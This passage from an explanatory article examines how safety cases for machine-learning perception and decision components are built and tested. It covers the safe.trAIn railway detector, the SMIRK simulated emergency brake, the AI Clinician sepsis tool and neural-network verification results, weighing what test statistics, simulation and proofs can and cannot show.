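| Clear weather | 90% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 10% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| All | 100% | 0.86 | 0.878 |

The overall difference is 0.018, so the detector meets the requirement, even though the difference in fog is 0.36. The synthetic fog is far too easy, but this is hard to see in the average because only a tenth of the images show fog. Schnitzer and colleagues say that the two datasets should contain the same proportions of weather conditions, but that does not help here because both are already 10% fog. The team would have to compare the scores separately for each condition. The formula also uses only the difference between the scores, so a detector that scored 0.40 on real images and 0.41 on synthetic ones would pass. Other requirements must therefore set a minimum score.

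Schnitzer and colleagues consider a comparison of scores insufficient because it depends heavily on the chosen datasets. They add a comparison of what happens inside the network. The team records how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to real and to synthetic images, then compares the two distributions:

Δ(P_real, P_synthetic) ≤ ε₃

P_real and P_synthetic are the distributions of neuron activity, and Δ measures the distance between them. For example, if a neuron is active for 70% of the real images and 40% of the synthetic ones, a simple measure would give a distance of 0.3. A large distance is a good reason to distrust the synthetic images, but a small one is less informative, because the distributions can be similar overall while the network still fails on particular real images.

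### Robustness

A standard definition of robust AI requires it to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. The team therefore uses the ODD to list the conditions that matter. For the track detector, these are sensor noise, poor lighting, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden tracks and geometric changes to the image. The requirement is:

mIoU(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition *i*

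Dᵢ is a set of images that show condition *i*, and vᵢ is the threshold for that condition, which should reflect how likely and how serious the condition is. Because each condition has its own threshold, good results in clear weather cannot make up for poor results in fog.

The team won't have enough real images of every condition, so it alters the real images it has, for instance by changing their brightness to imitate different lighting. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the team must then justify treating the altered images as realistic. The evidence for robustness can therefore be no stronger than the evidence about the reality gap, which is the difference between the altered images and real ones.

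The list of conditions may also be incomplete, so Schnitzer and colleagues search for other conditions that make the detector perform worse, which they call a counterfactual analysis. They set a threshold for the score on the images this search produces.

Schnitzer et al. give no value for any threshold and report no measurements of the track detector. They also explicitly do not claim that their metrics are sufficient to show that a concern is absent. The example shows how to organize the evidence, but not whether the detector would pass.

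### The development process and the operating conditions

Railway companies usually update safety-critical software only every few months or years because each new assessment takes a long time. A learned component will probably need more frequent updates, for example when its surroundings change or monitoring reveals a fault. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the process that safe.trAIn designed for such updates. The process combines MLOps, the practice of developing and operating machine learning in one continuous cycle, with the engineering of the train and the work on the safety case.

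Engineers first test the model alone, then together with the other software in simulation, then on the real hardware with real sensors, and finally on the railway. In the first field tests, the system runs in "shadow mode", collecting data without controlling the train. An independent assessor must approve the safety case before the train enters service. During operation, the train must detect situations that the developers did not consider, respond safely (for example by switching to a safe state) and send data back for the next version.

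*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) explains how the Landscape fits into this process. The team assigns each verifiable requirement to one or more stages and applies the relevant metric or measure there. Software can produce many of the test results automatically whenever the model changes, but it can't replace expert reviews, which are likely to limit how quickly a company can release updates.

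All of this depends on the ODD. If the ODD omits flooded track, for example, the team has no reason to collect images of it or set a threshold for it. In 2024, researchers from the Fraunhofer research organization and Siemens, led by Gereon Weiß, published a separate safety argument based on the ODD. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, it combines several kinds of evidence that the ODD is sufficiently complete and consistent.

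In *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report on its part of the project, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe how they developed the ODD. They distinguish a taxonomy, which lists everything that can vary on a railway, from a description, which gives the limits for a particular train. For example, the taxonomy might include visibility, and the description might set a minimum of 500 metres. Experts from across the project reviewed both repeatedly. Fraunhofer also built software that compares an ODD with the labels in a dataset. The software could show that the description included snow but no image had that label, though it could not detect a condition missing from the taxonomy. The taxonomy later became the starting point for DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification for railway ODDs.

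### What the project achieved

Zeller and Schnitzer went through all 22 concerns for the train's obstacle detection:

| Outcome | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and tests exist | 7 | Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, poor separation of training and test data, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documentation can deal with it | 6 | Poor planning of performance requirements, insufficient documentation, too little transparency, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design |
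| Software practice, hardware tests or field tests can deal with it | 3 | Integration problems, hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| The separate ODD argument deals with it | 1 | Inadequate specification of the ODD |
| The project did not demonstrate mitigation | 4 | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| The project judged it irrelevant | 1 | Concept drift |

The project therefore named methods for 17 of the 22 concerns, but this does not mean that the obstacle detector passed tests for them. Weiß and colleagues report that the project could judge only qualitatively how much each metric contributed to the safety case, because nobody had defined thresholds for the metrics. They expect that a quantitative judgement will be possible once somebody derives thresholds for a real train.

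The Fraunhofer report includes a test of a development version of the person detector on RailSem19, a public collection of railway images. The detector found 849 of the 4,995 pedestrians, or 17%, and raised 69 false alarms. The 17% probably understates its performance, because the total includes people far from the track or only a few pixels tall. The researchers assumed that the detector should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall, but could miss people under 30 pixels. However, it also missed people in crowded streets and sometimes found one person but not the next. The researchers suggested that the ODD might have to exclude inner-city areas. They could not repeat the test on images from the project's test site, because those images contained only two people.

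The four unresolved concerns all involve inputs that differ from the data on which the developers trained or tested the network:

- **Synthetic data.** The project had a theoretical argument for dealing with the reality gap but could not demonstrate that the gap was small enough. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has done so.
- **Corner cases.** Engineers need a way to find the rare, difficult situations within an ODD and show that the model handles them. They also need a detector that reliably notices inputs unlike the training data.
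- **Uncertainty.** A network should indicate when it is unsure. Willers and colleagues note that some common types of network can give extremely confident answers for inputs far from their training data. Zeller and Schnitzer state that the project did not address this concern.
- **Data drift.** The train has to notice when its surroundings have changed or its performance has dropped. Methods for this exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

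These gaps are serious for a train that runs through open country, where it will keep encountering things its developers never photographed. The problem with synthetic data also weakens one of the 17 more favourable results. Zeller and Schnitzer count robustness among the concerns that existing tests can address, but the tests in the track detector example use altered images. If the team can't show that these images are realistic, a good robustness score is much weaker evidence.

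The decision to ignore concept drift is also questionable. Zeller and Schnitzer argue that the obstacles will not change significantly, since humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is true of human bodies, but concept drift usually means that the right answer for the same input has changed. For example, if the operator decided in ten years that trains must also brake for deer, the correct response to a picture of a deer would change. A better argument would be that the operator will review the detector whenever the rules change.

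### Are the premises true?

The argument needs a list that contains every important concern. The list has grown from nine entries to 22, and even the safe.trAIn versions differ. Zeller and Schnitzer number data drift 21st, while Weiß and colleagues number it 23rd. Zeller and Schnitzer say that such lists "do not claim to be complete" and advise teams to extend them. With an incomplete list, a team can claim only that it has dealt with the concerns it knows about. A team that treats each concern separately can also overlook problems that arise when concerns combine. For example, poor labels for distant track and a slight loss of performance in fog might each be acceptable, but together they could make the detector miss the distant track altogether.

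The sub-goals must also together cover the whole of the original concern. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that information can get lost when a team breaks a concern down, and note that safety cases built from the top down generally have this problem. In the robustness test, for example, the six kinds of condition form 15 possible pairs, such as bad weather with a dirty lens, and a detector could pass all six tests separately but fail on a pair. A team may define a pair as a condition of its own, but the method does not require this.

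There is also no established way to decide when a team has enough metrics. The safe.trAIn partners considered checking their metrics against the evidence a GSN safety case requires, but this works only if the safety case is already complete and of good quality. They also considered checking them against standards, but found the standards too abstract.

I think the thresholds are the weakest part.

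The team must choose the thresholds before it measures, but meeting a threshold for one component is only weak evidence that the whole train is safe. Suppose a label marks 10,000 pixels as track and only 100 of them lie more than 300 metres ahead. A detector that finds all the nearer track and none of the distant track has an IoU of 0.99. Despite this high score, it could be unsafe on a fast train, which may need more than 300 metres to stop.

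Willers and colleagues make the same point about cars, but with a harmless error. A car travelling at 30 km/h is in no danger of hitting a pedestrian 500 metres away, yet common metrics count missing that pedestrian as heavily as missing someone directly in front of the car. In both cases, the score gives every pixel or person the same weight, whatever the consequences of an error.

Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can create a false sense of confidence. Zeller (2025), in the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, also questioned machine-learning metrics and thresholds, asking, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" Schnitzer and colleagues want experts in safety, AI and railways to discuss the evidence together. This is sensible, but a requirement with a clear threshold still depends on a judgement about where to set it.

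Fraunhofer developed software that partly addresses the problem of misleading averages. It labels each pedestrian in a dataset by features such as age and clothing, then searches for the combinations of features on which a detector does worst. Safety engineers can compare these weak groups with the ODD. But the automatic labels are often wrong for less obvious features, so the software may report a weakness that does not exist or miss a real one.

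### Leaving out deliberate attacks

The remaining premise is that the team may ignore adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an image or a scene to make the network fail. Schnitzer and colleagues justify this by saying that the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and that researchers disagree about whether testing and strengthening a model against attacks does much good.

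The second reason does not support the conclusion, because an attack is more dangerous, and no less likely, if the available defences work badly. The first reason would be enough if it were well founded, but the likelihood of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate from experience, especially when no driverless regional trains are in service yet.

Willers and colleagues had already described a fairly easy attack, in which the attacker places a specially designed patch in the surroundings and does not need to break into the vehicle's computer. Railways may be particularly exposed because trains follow fixed routes, so a patch beside the line could affect every train that passed. But people can already put heavy objects on the track, and a train that combines cameras with other sensors would be harder to fool. To make a convincing argument, the team should compare these risks, name the protections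 and state when it will reconsider its decision, for instance after the first known attempt.

### No probability of harm

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with the concerns gives no estimate of the system's probability of causing harm, so even if all the premises were true, the method would not show how often the train would injure somebody. Accurate labels and a small reality gap are reasons to trust the detector, but nobody can convert them into a number of missed people per thousand encounters.

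For this reason, the project did not rely on the method alone. In Zeller's account, the method belongs to only one of the five parts of the safety case, the development process. Each part is meant to compensate for weaknesses in the others, but this has yet to be shown for the whole train. Lennart Kilian, one of the method's developers, spoke about the project at the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025). His abstract describes system-level safety measures as important despite limited evaluation so far. The project also set a separate target for the detector, a failure rate of about 1% when it is needed. Engineers can check this only by testing the detector on scenes where they know the right answer.

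## Evidence from test sets and simulation

Before testing a detector, a team has to decide what failure rate would be acceptable. The safe.trAIn project's target is a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the detector may miss at most one dangerous obstacle in a hundred.

Thomas and Conrad describe three ways of setting such a limit under European railway rules. A company can follow an accepted code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare its system with a similar one already in use. There is no accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. The other obvious comparison is with a human train driver. The project's 1% figure builds on an explicit risk estimate.

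### The human driver as a baseline

A simple approach assumes that a driver makes about one error per thousand hours, which would set a demanding standard for a machine. But Thomas and Conrad also cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues, which found that even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions, because they have little chance of seeing the obstacle and reacting in time.

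The choice between these figures changes what the safety case has to prove. If the claim is that the train is as good as a driver who avoids 30% of collisions, a train that hit the obstacle in seven out of ten encounters would satisfy it. The 1% target is far stricter, but it measures detection rather than collisions. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop. If somebody steps onto the track 200 metres ahead, the train will hit them even if the detector reports them at once. A fair comparison would use the same encounters and the same outcome for both figures.

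The hourly figure has a similar problem because it depends on how often obstacles appear. If one appears every hundred hours, a detector that misses 1% of obstacles will miss one every 10,000 hours, which is ten times better than the assumed driver. If one appears every hour, the same detector will miss one every 100 hours, which is ten times worse than the driver. A German working group is preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of drivers' performance that may settle some of this.

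### How many tests support a 1% failure rate

Suppose that a detector fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, and that the encounters are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. The chance of passing *n* encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 encounters, so a clean record of 100 is not convincing. The team adds encounters until this chance falls to a small value α, usually 5%:

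(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, *n* is 298.07, which rounds up to 299. The same formula gives the cost of other targets:

| Claim | Evidence without any failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails in at most 70% of encounters | 3 encounters |
| Fails in at most 1% of encounters | 299 encounters |
| Fails in at most 0.1% of encounters | 2,995 encounters |
| Makes at most one error per thousand hours | About 3,000 hours |

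For small failure rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*, so test sets can support a claimed failure rate of 1%, but claims about very rare events such as road deaths would require an enormous number of test miles.

Confidence of 95% means that a detector with a failure rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Even a detector that fails in 0.5% of encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a failure rate of about 0.035%.

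A test that allows one failure needs 473 encounters, and the team has to choose it in advance. If the team plans for 299 and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a detector with a 1% failure rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers retrain the detector after a failure, the count goes back to zero because the earlier results belong to a different model.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

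Errors in neighbouring video frames are not independent, as in the AMLAS example of majority voting. A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 299 frames in about half a minute, but if they all show the same track worker, the team has tested only one encounter.

Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of frames from test sequences is equivalent to by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames in each sequence and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sequence. For example, 300 sequences of 100 frames are equivalent to 30,000 independent trials if ρ is 0, 594 if ρ is 0.5, and 300 if ρ is 1. The safest choice is to treat each encounter as one trial and ask whether the detector reported the person in time.

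Even separate encounters can be too similar to meet the assumption behind the formula. For example, three hundred encounters filmed on one afternoon with the same two actors would provide the required number but too little variety.

The encounters must also be a random sample of those that the system will meet, because testing on unrepresentative cases can miss poor performance, however many cases are used. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that hospitals in the United States had already deployed the model widely when independent validation found that it detected only 33% of cases.

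A random sample still estimates only the average failure rate. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, a sample of 299 will include about six foggy encounters. A detector that failed in a third of the foggy encounters and nowhere else would have an overall failure rate of 0.67%, which is within the target.

### Testing each part of the operating conditions

Dividing the ODD into small pieces, a partial remedy that Thomas and Conrad describe, avoids relying on a single average. Schleiss and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called the pieces micro operational design domains, or micro-ODDs. One micro-ODD might be an adult standing on the track at dusk in light rain, 200 to 300 metres ahead.

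Thomas and Conrad give no sample sizes, but these can be calculated with the zero-failure formula. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, four ranges of distance and five kinds of obstacle make 240 micro-ODDs. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% in each requires 240 × 299 = 71,760 independent encounters without a failure. An ODD for open railway would need more than four features, and each added feature multiplies the total by its number of categories.

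If the detector passes in all 240 micro-ODDs, the team can claim 95% confidence that every one meets the limit, because even a single micro-ODD over the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This claim no longer holds if the team removes the micro-ODDs that fail and keeps the rest. If 40 are slightly over the limit, about two will pass by luck and stay in the ODD, so a team that intends to trim its ODD this way needs a stricter test for each micro-ODD.

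The team could save effort by accepting a higher failure rate in rare conditions. In a micro-ODD that accounts for 1% of all encounters, a 10% limit takes only 29 encounters to support and adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. But anyone on the track in those conditions would face ten times the usual risk.

Micro-ODDs also depend on people choosing the right features. Weather, light and distance are obvious choices, but clothing, a less obvious one, also mattered in the most complete public example of a tested component.

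### SMIRK, a full safety case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. They kept the ODD simple by restricting it to a rural road in clear daytime weather, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

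SMIRK uses a radar to track objects ahead, and if the car is less than four seconds from a collision with one, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the image before the car brakes. The cage relies partly on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs objects poorly if they are unlike its training images, so the cage rejects the detection when the reconstruction error is large. This is meant to prevent ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

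All the images came from scripts that moved eight human figures and five simple shapes in front of a stationary car. The developers trained the network on three of the figures. Engineers from another company then tested it on three figures that the developers had not used: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The verification set has 208,884 images, but these come from only 1,888 runs, with about 110 images each. The developers kept each sequence together when they divided the training data because neighbouring frames were almost identical. For the same reason, the verification set contains at most 1,888 independent trials, using only three figures.

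| Verification images within 80 metres | Network alone | Network with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, out of 152,186 | 210 (0.14%) | 2,972 (1.95%) |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the cage brought them within the limit but multiplied the number of missed pedestrians by 14. All 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker, probably because nobody in the training images looked enough like him. On the developers' own test set, where the figures wore casual or business casual clothes, the cage had added only 20 misses at this range.

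A single wrong rejection by the cage could prevent the car from braking at all, because SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one of these results is doubtful. As written, the requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. The measured figure was 2.3%, which passes only because the results table uses a limit of 3%.

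They also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was initially travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. This still counted as a pass because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

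If the 25 scenarios had been random encounters, passing all of them would support a failure rate of at most 11%. They were not random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how little 25 tests can prove. SMIRK never braked unnecessarily in 13 further scenarios, but these contained only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so they don't show how it would respond to deer or road signs.

AMLAS required 34 documents, datasets and other items for this one component on an almost empty road. Zeller and Schnitzer call the resulting argument "huge" and doubt whether it is complete and detailed enough. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real car. They left out deliberate attacks, gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and did not work out which parts of the case would hold for a real car.

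### Do failures in simulation predict real ones?

A simulator can hide failures that occur in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that never occur in reality, which wastes engineers' time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both problems in an experiment with a small model car on indoor tracks.

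The researchers compared real runs with three substitutes. In the first, the whole run was simulated. In the second, the real car moved around the track but received simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the real car used its own sensors, and software inserted virtual objects into their data. They tested both a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a conventional system that finds obstacles with a distance sensor and then plans a path. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

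| Driving system and scenario | Real runs | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 3/3 |
| Distance sensor, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
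| Distance sensor, obstacles on and after a bend | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Distance sensor, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not tested | 0/3 |

Full simulation gave the right result in the three cases with no failures and the wrong result in the three with failures. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every case.

The failure counts are small, though. If full simulation and reality had the same failure rate, all four distance-sensor failures would still occur in only one of the two settings about 8% of the time, and all three of the camera network's failures in the new room would do so about 10% of the time. The evidence for a difference in false alarms on the bend is much stronger, with a corresponding probability of 0.8%. These false alarms may have occurred simply because the researchers had trained the network only on real images.

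To find the cause of the distance-sensor failures, they gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. Perception was therefore the problem, and the simulation had hidden it because the simulated sensor performed better than the real one. The simulator's model of the car also had errors, such as making left turns 45% too tight. But with perception errors removed, the simulated path stayed within about 25 centimetres of the real one.

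These results may not apply to a full-size car on a road, but they show why 299 successful runs in a simulator cannot support a claim about real failures unless the team also bounds the gap between simulation and reality. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus *d*, the share of encounters that fail in reality but pass in simulation. If the team splits its 1% target equally between the two, it must show that *d* is at most 0.5%. That takes 598 real encounters, each repeated in the simulator, with none that fails in reality but passes in simulation. This is twice as many real encounters as the team would need to test the 1% target directly.

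Simulation saves real tests only if the team can reuse the same comparison between simulated and real results, for example for later versions of the software. The team would then have to argue that the gap between simulation and reality has not grown, which is difficult because a retrained network may respond to different details of the image. Simulation is easier to justify for finding failures, because engineers can check each one in reality.

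Research on the gap between simulation and reality seldom provides the comparison that a safety case needs. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Although 94% reported some measurement or validation, only 61 studies combined different kinds of measure, such as sensor realism and the car's behaviour. A study that makes simulated images more realistic may not show whether a car that passes a test in the simulator would also pass it on the road.

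How realistic a simulator has to be depends on its use. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, pointed out that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing its sensors. For example, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers who simulate rain should not only set the right amount but also check that the rain is realistic and affects the perception system as real rain does.

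### Testing treatment decisions on hospital records

There is no good simulator for sepsis, and experimenting on patients to find the limits of safe treatment would be unethical. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) therefore used hospital records to test the AI Clinician, a program trained by reinforcement learning on past treatment to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block and suggests a dose of each treatment (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*).

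Guided by AMLAS, Festor and colleagues defined four hazards, each of which combines a patient's condition with a clearly unsuitable dose. They then counted how often clinicians had made the unsafe decision:

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
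| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.9% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe doses than clinicians had given for three of the hazards, but there was no significant difference for low blood pressure combined with low venous pressure. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for each unsafe decision. Of the clinicians' 984,269 recorded decisions, 21,489 were unsafe. The original version recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions and the retrained version 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

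Most of the records behind the retrained program's overall rate of 1.9% show patients to whom none of the hazards applied. The figure to compare with a probability of failure on demand is the rate of unsafe recommendations in situations where the program could have made one. The four conditions occurred at most 158,028 times in total, so this rate was at least 12%.

The comparison with clinicians has the same weakness as the comparison with train drivers. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably correct. For example, a doctor may deliberately keep a patient's blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage, or leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. The reason is not always recorded, so the clinicians may look less safe than they were.

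Festor and colleagues also report these totals for the training data, so the results don't show how the program would treat new patients. Their significance tests treat the decisions as independent, although many concern the same patient a few hours apart. They did not assess whether patients would have done better or test the program in a hospital. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

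*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records. Those records can't show how a patient would have fared on a different dose, a limit that also applies to the vasopressor software Habli and colleagues describe. The review accepts using such programs to advise doctors, but calls for stronger evidence before they treat patients unsupervised.

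## Evidence from proof, redundancy and runtime checks

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, unlike a set of tests. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition. For a network *f* and an input *x*, the proof has to show that, for every input x₀:

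if ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x)

Here argmax f(x) is the class to which the network gives the highest score, and ε is the largest distance from *x* that the proof covers. Researchers usually measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel. If ε is 2/255, each pixel may become up to two steps lighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and all pixels may change at once in any pattern. This includes patterns designed by an attacker, a threat that the safe.trAIn project left out of its case.

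Fog is a much bigger change. It might lighten a dark coat from 30 to 150 on the same scale, which is 60 times the permitted two steps, so a proof about the clear picture does not apply to the foggy one. If none of the developers' images shows a fallen tree, a picture of one is not within ε of any image they have a proof for. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the network misses a person in *x*, it misses them in every nearby image too.

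*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) confirms that a guarantee for a fixed ε does not generally extend to other kinds of change. In the driving experiments of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a slight change in the sun's height could greatly affect recognition of a stop sign, although the researchers had also altered the sign.

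### How a program proves robustness

Suppose a tiny network outputs "person" whenever 2a − b is more than 0.5, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. If *a* is between 0.5 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.3 and 0.4, then 2a − b is between 0.6 and 0.9. This short calculation proves that the network outputs "person" for every combination of *a* and *b* in those ranges.

In a deep network, the program repeats this for each layer, and the ranges can become much wider than the real ones. For example, if two neurons both output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that treats them as unrelated will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the original range in half and checking each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best programs track many such relationships and split the remaining problem into cases, but the number of cases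 can grow exponentially. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the choice between complete methods, which are too slow for large networks, and faster ones, which often fail to prove properties that are true.

Engineers could try to prove robustness to fog by adding a second network that generates foggy images from a few settings, such as density. The proof would cover every setting within a range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such a method and warns that the result depends on how well the generated images match reality. The reality gap therefore affects proofs as well as tests.

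### What current programs can prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are some of its results:

| Task | Networks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
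|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 45 networks with 5 inputs and 300 neurons each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs | 1 network with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Detecting objects in images of 52 by 52 pixels | 1 simplified detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
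| Recognizing traffic signs | 3 networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of tasks in the main part, compared with 24 a year later. But the overall success rate of 94% is weak evidence about the networks in trains and cars, because the participants vote on which tasks to include, and almost a third of the tasks involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Some tasks for the largest network change a single pixel. Another set covers camera movements, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

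The object detector is closest to what a vehicle needs. Its designers made it easier to verify by replacing the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network. A full HD camera image has over 700 times as many pixels as the images in these tasks. The prospects are worse for verifying segmentation networks, such as the train's track detector, which classify every pixel. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), formal methods give no useful bounds for large networks that segment high-resolution images.

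The traffic sign results show that a network can be accurate without being provably robust. α,β-CROWN could not prove a single robustness property for any of the three networks, although one of them recognized 96% of the signs in a German test set. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it then makes more mistakes. One network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 84% of its test images correctly, and the program proved robustness for 66%. When the same design was trained for ε = 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

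The programs can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The designers had removed any tasks with known counterexamples, so the competition could not show whether ACT's extra proofs were correct.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested programs that analyse a network's actual code, and these programs solved fewer than 10% of the tasks that contained a whole network. These limits matter for claim G5.8 in AMLAS, that the mathematical model in a proof represents the trained network.

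Proof is most useful for networks such as those that advise aircraft. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify a range of flight situations and prove a property for all of them. Proof is less useful for networks that detect people in images, because nobody can specify in pixel values every way that a person might look.

### Moving the burden to a simpler checker

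Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In a doer-checker pair, a complex component (the doer) proposes an answer or action, and a simpler one (the checker) can reject it. The safety case then depends mainly on the checker, which engineers can write and verify by conventional methods. Such a checker is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a learned component's inputs or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe response.

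A safety shield compares each proposed action with a model of what is safe. For example, it might stop a train from passing a red signal. In certified control, the doer must supply a certificate containing the evidence for its answer, and the checker tests this evidence against fixed rules.

*How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), by the safety engineering company CLEARSY, describes a similar design developed for the International Union of Railways. A neural network uses camera images to propose that the track is free, and a separate controller checks the result against rules, such as those on gauge and curvature. CLEARSY concludes that safety depends only on the controller. That is true only if the rules cover everything that could make the result wrong. Checking the gauge and curvature of the rails, for example, would not reveal a person standing between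 them.

An out-of-distribution monitor checks the input instead. It measures how much an image differs from the training data and raises an alarm above some threshold. SMIRK's safety cage works this way, but it responded to unfamiliar images by preventing the car from braking, when slowing down would have been safer. Frequent false alarms are another problem. At ten frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames will flag 36 an hour. The monitor also can't help when the network makes a mistake on an image that looks familiar.

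### Checking train signs

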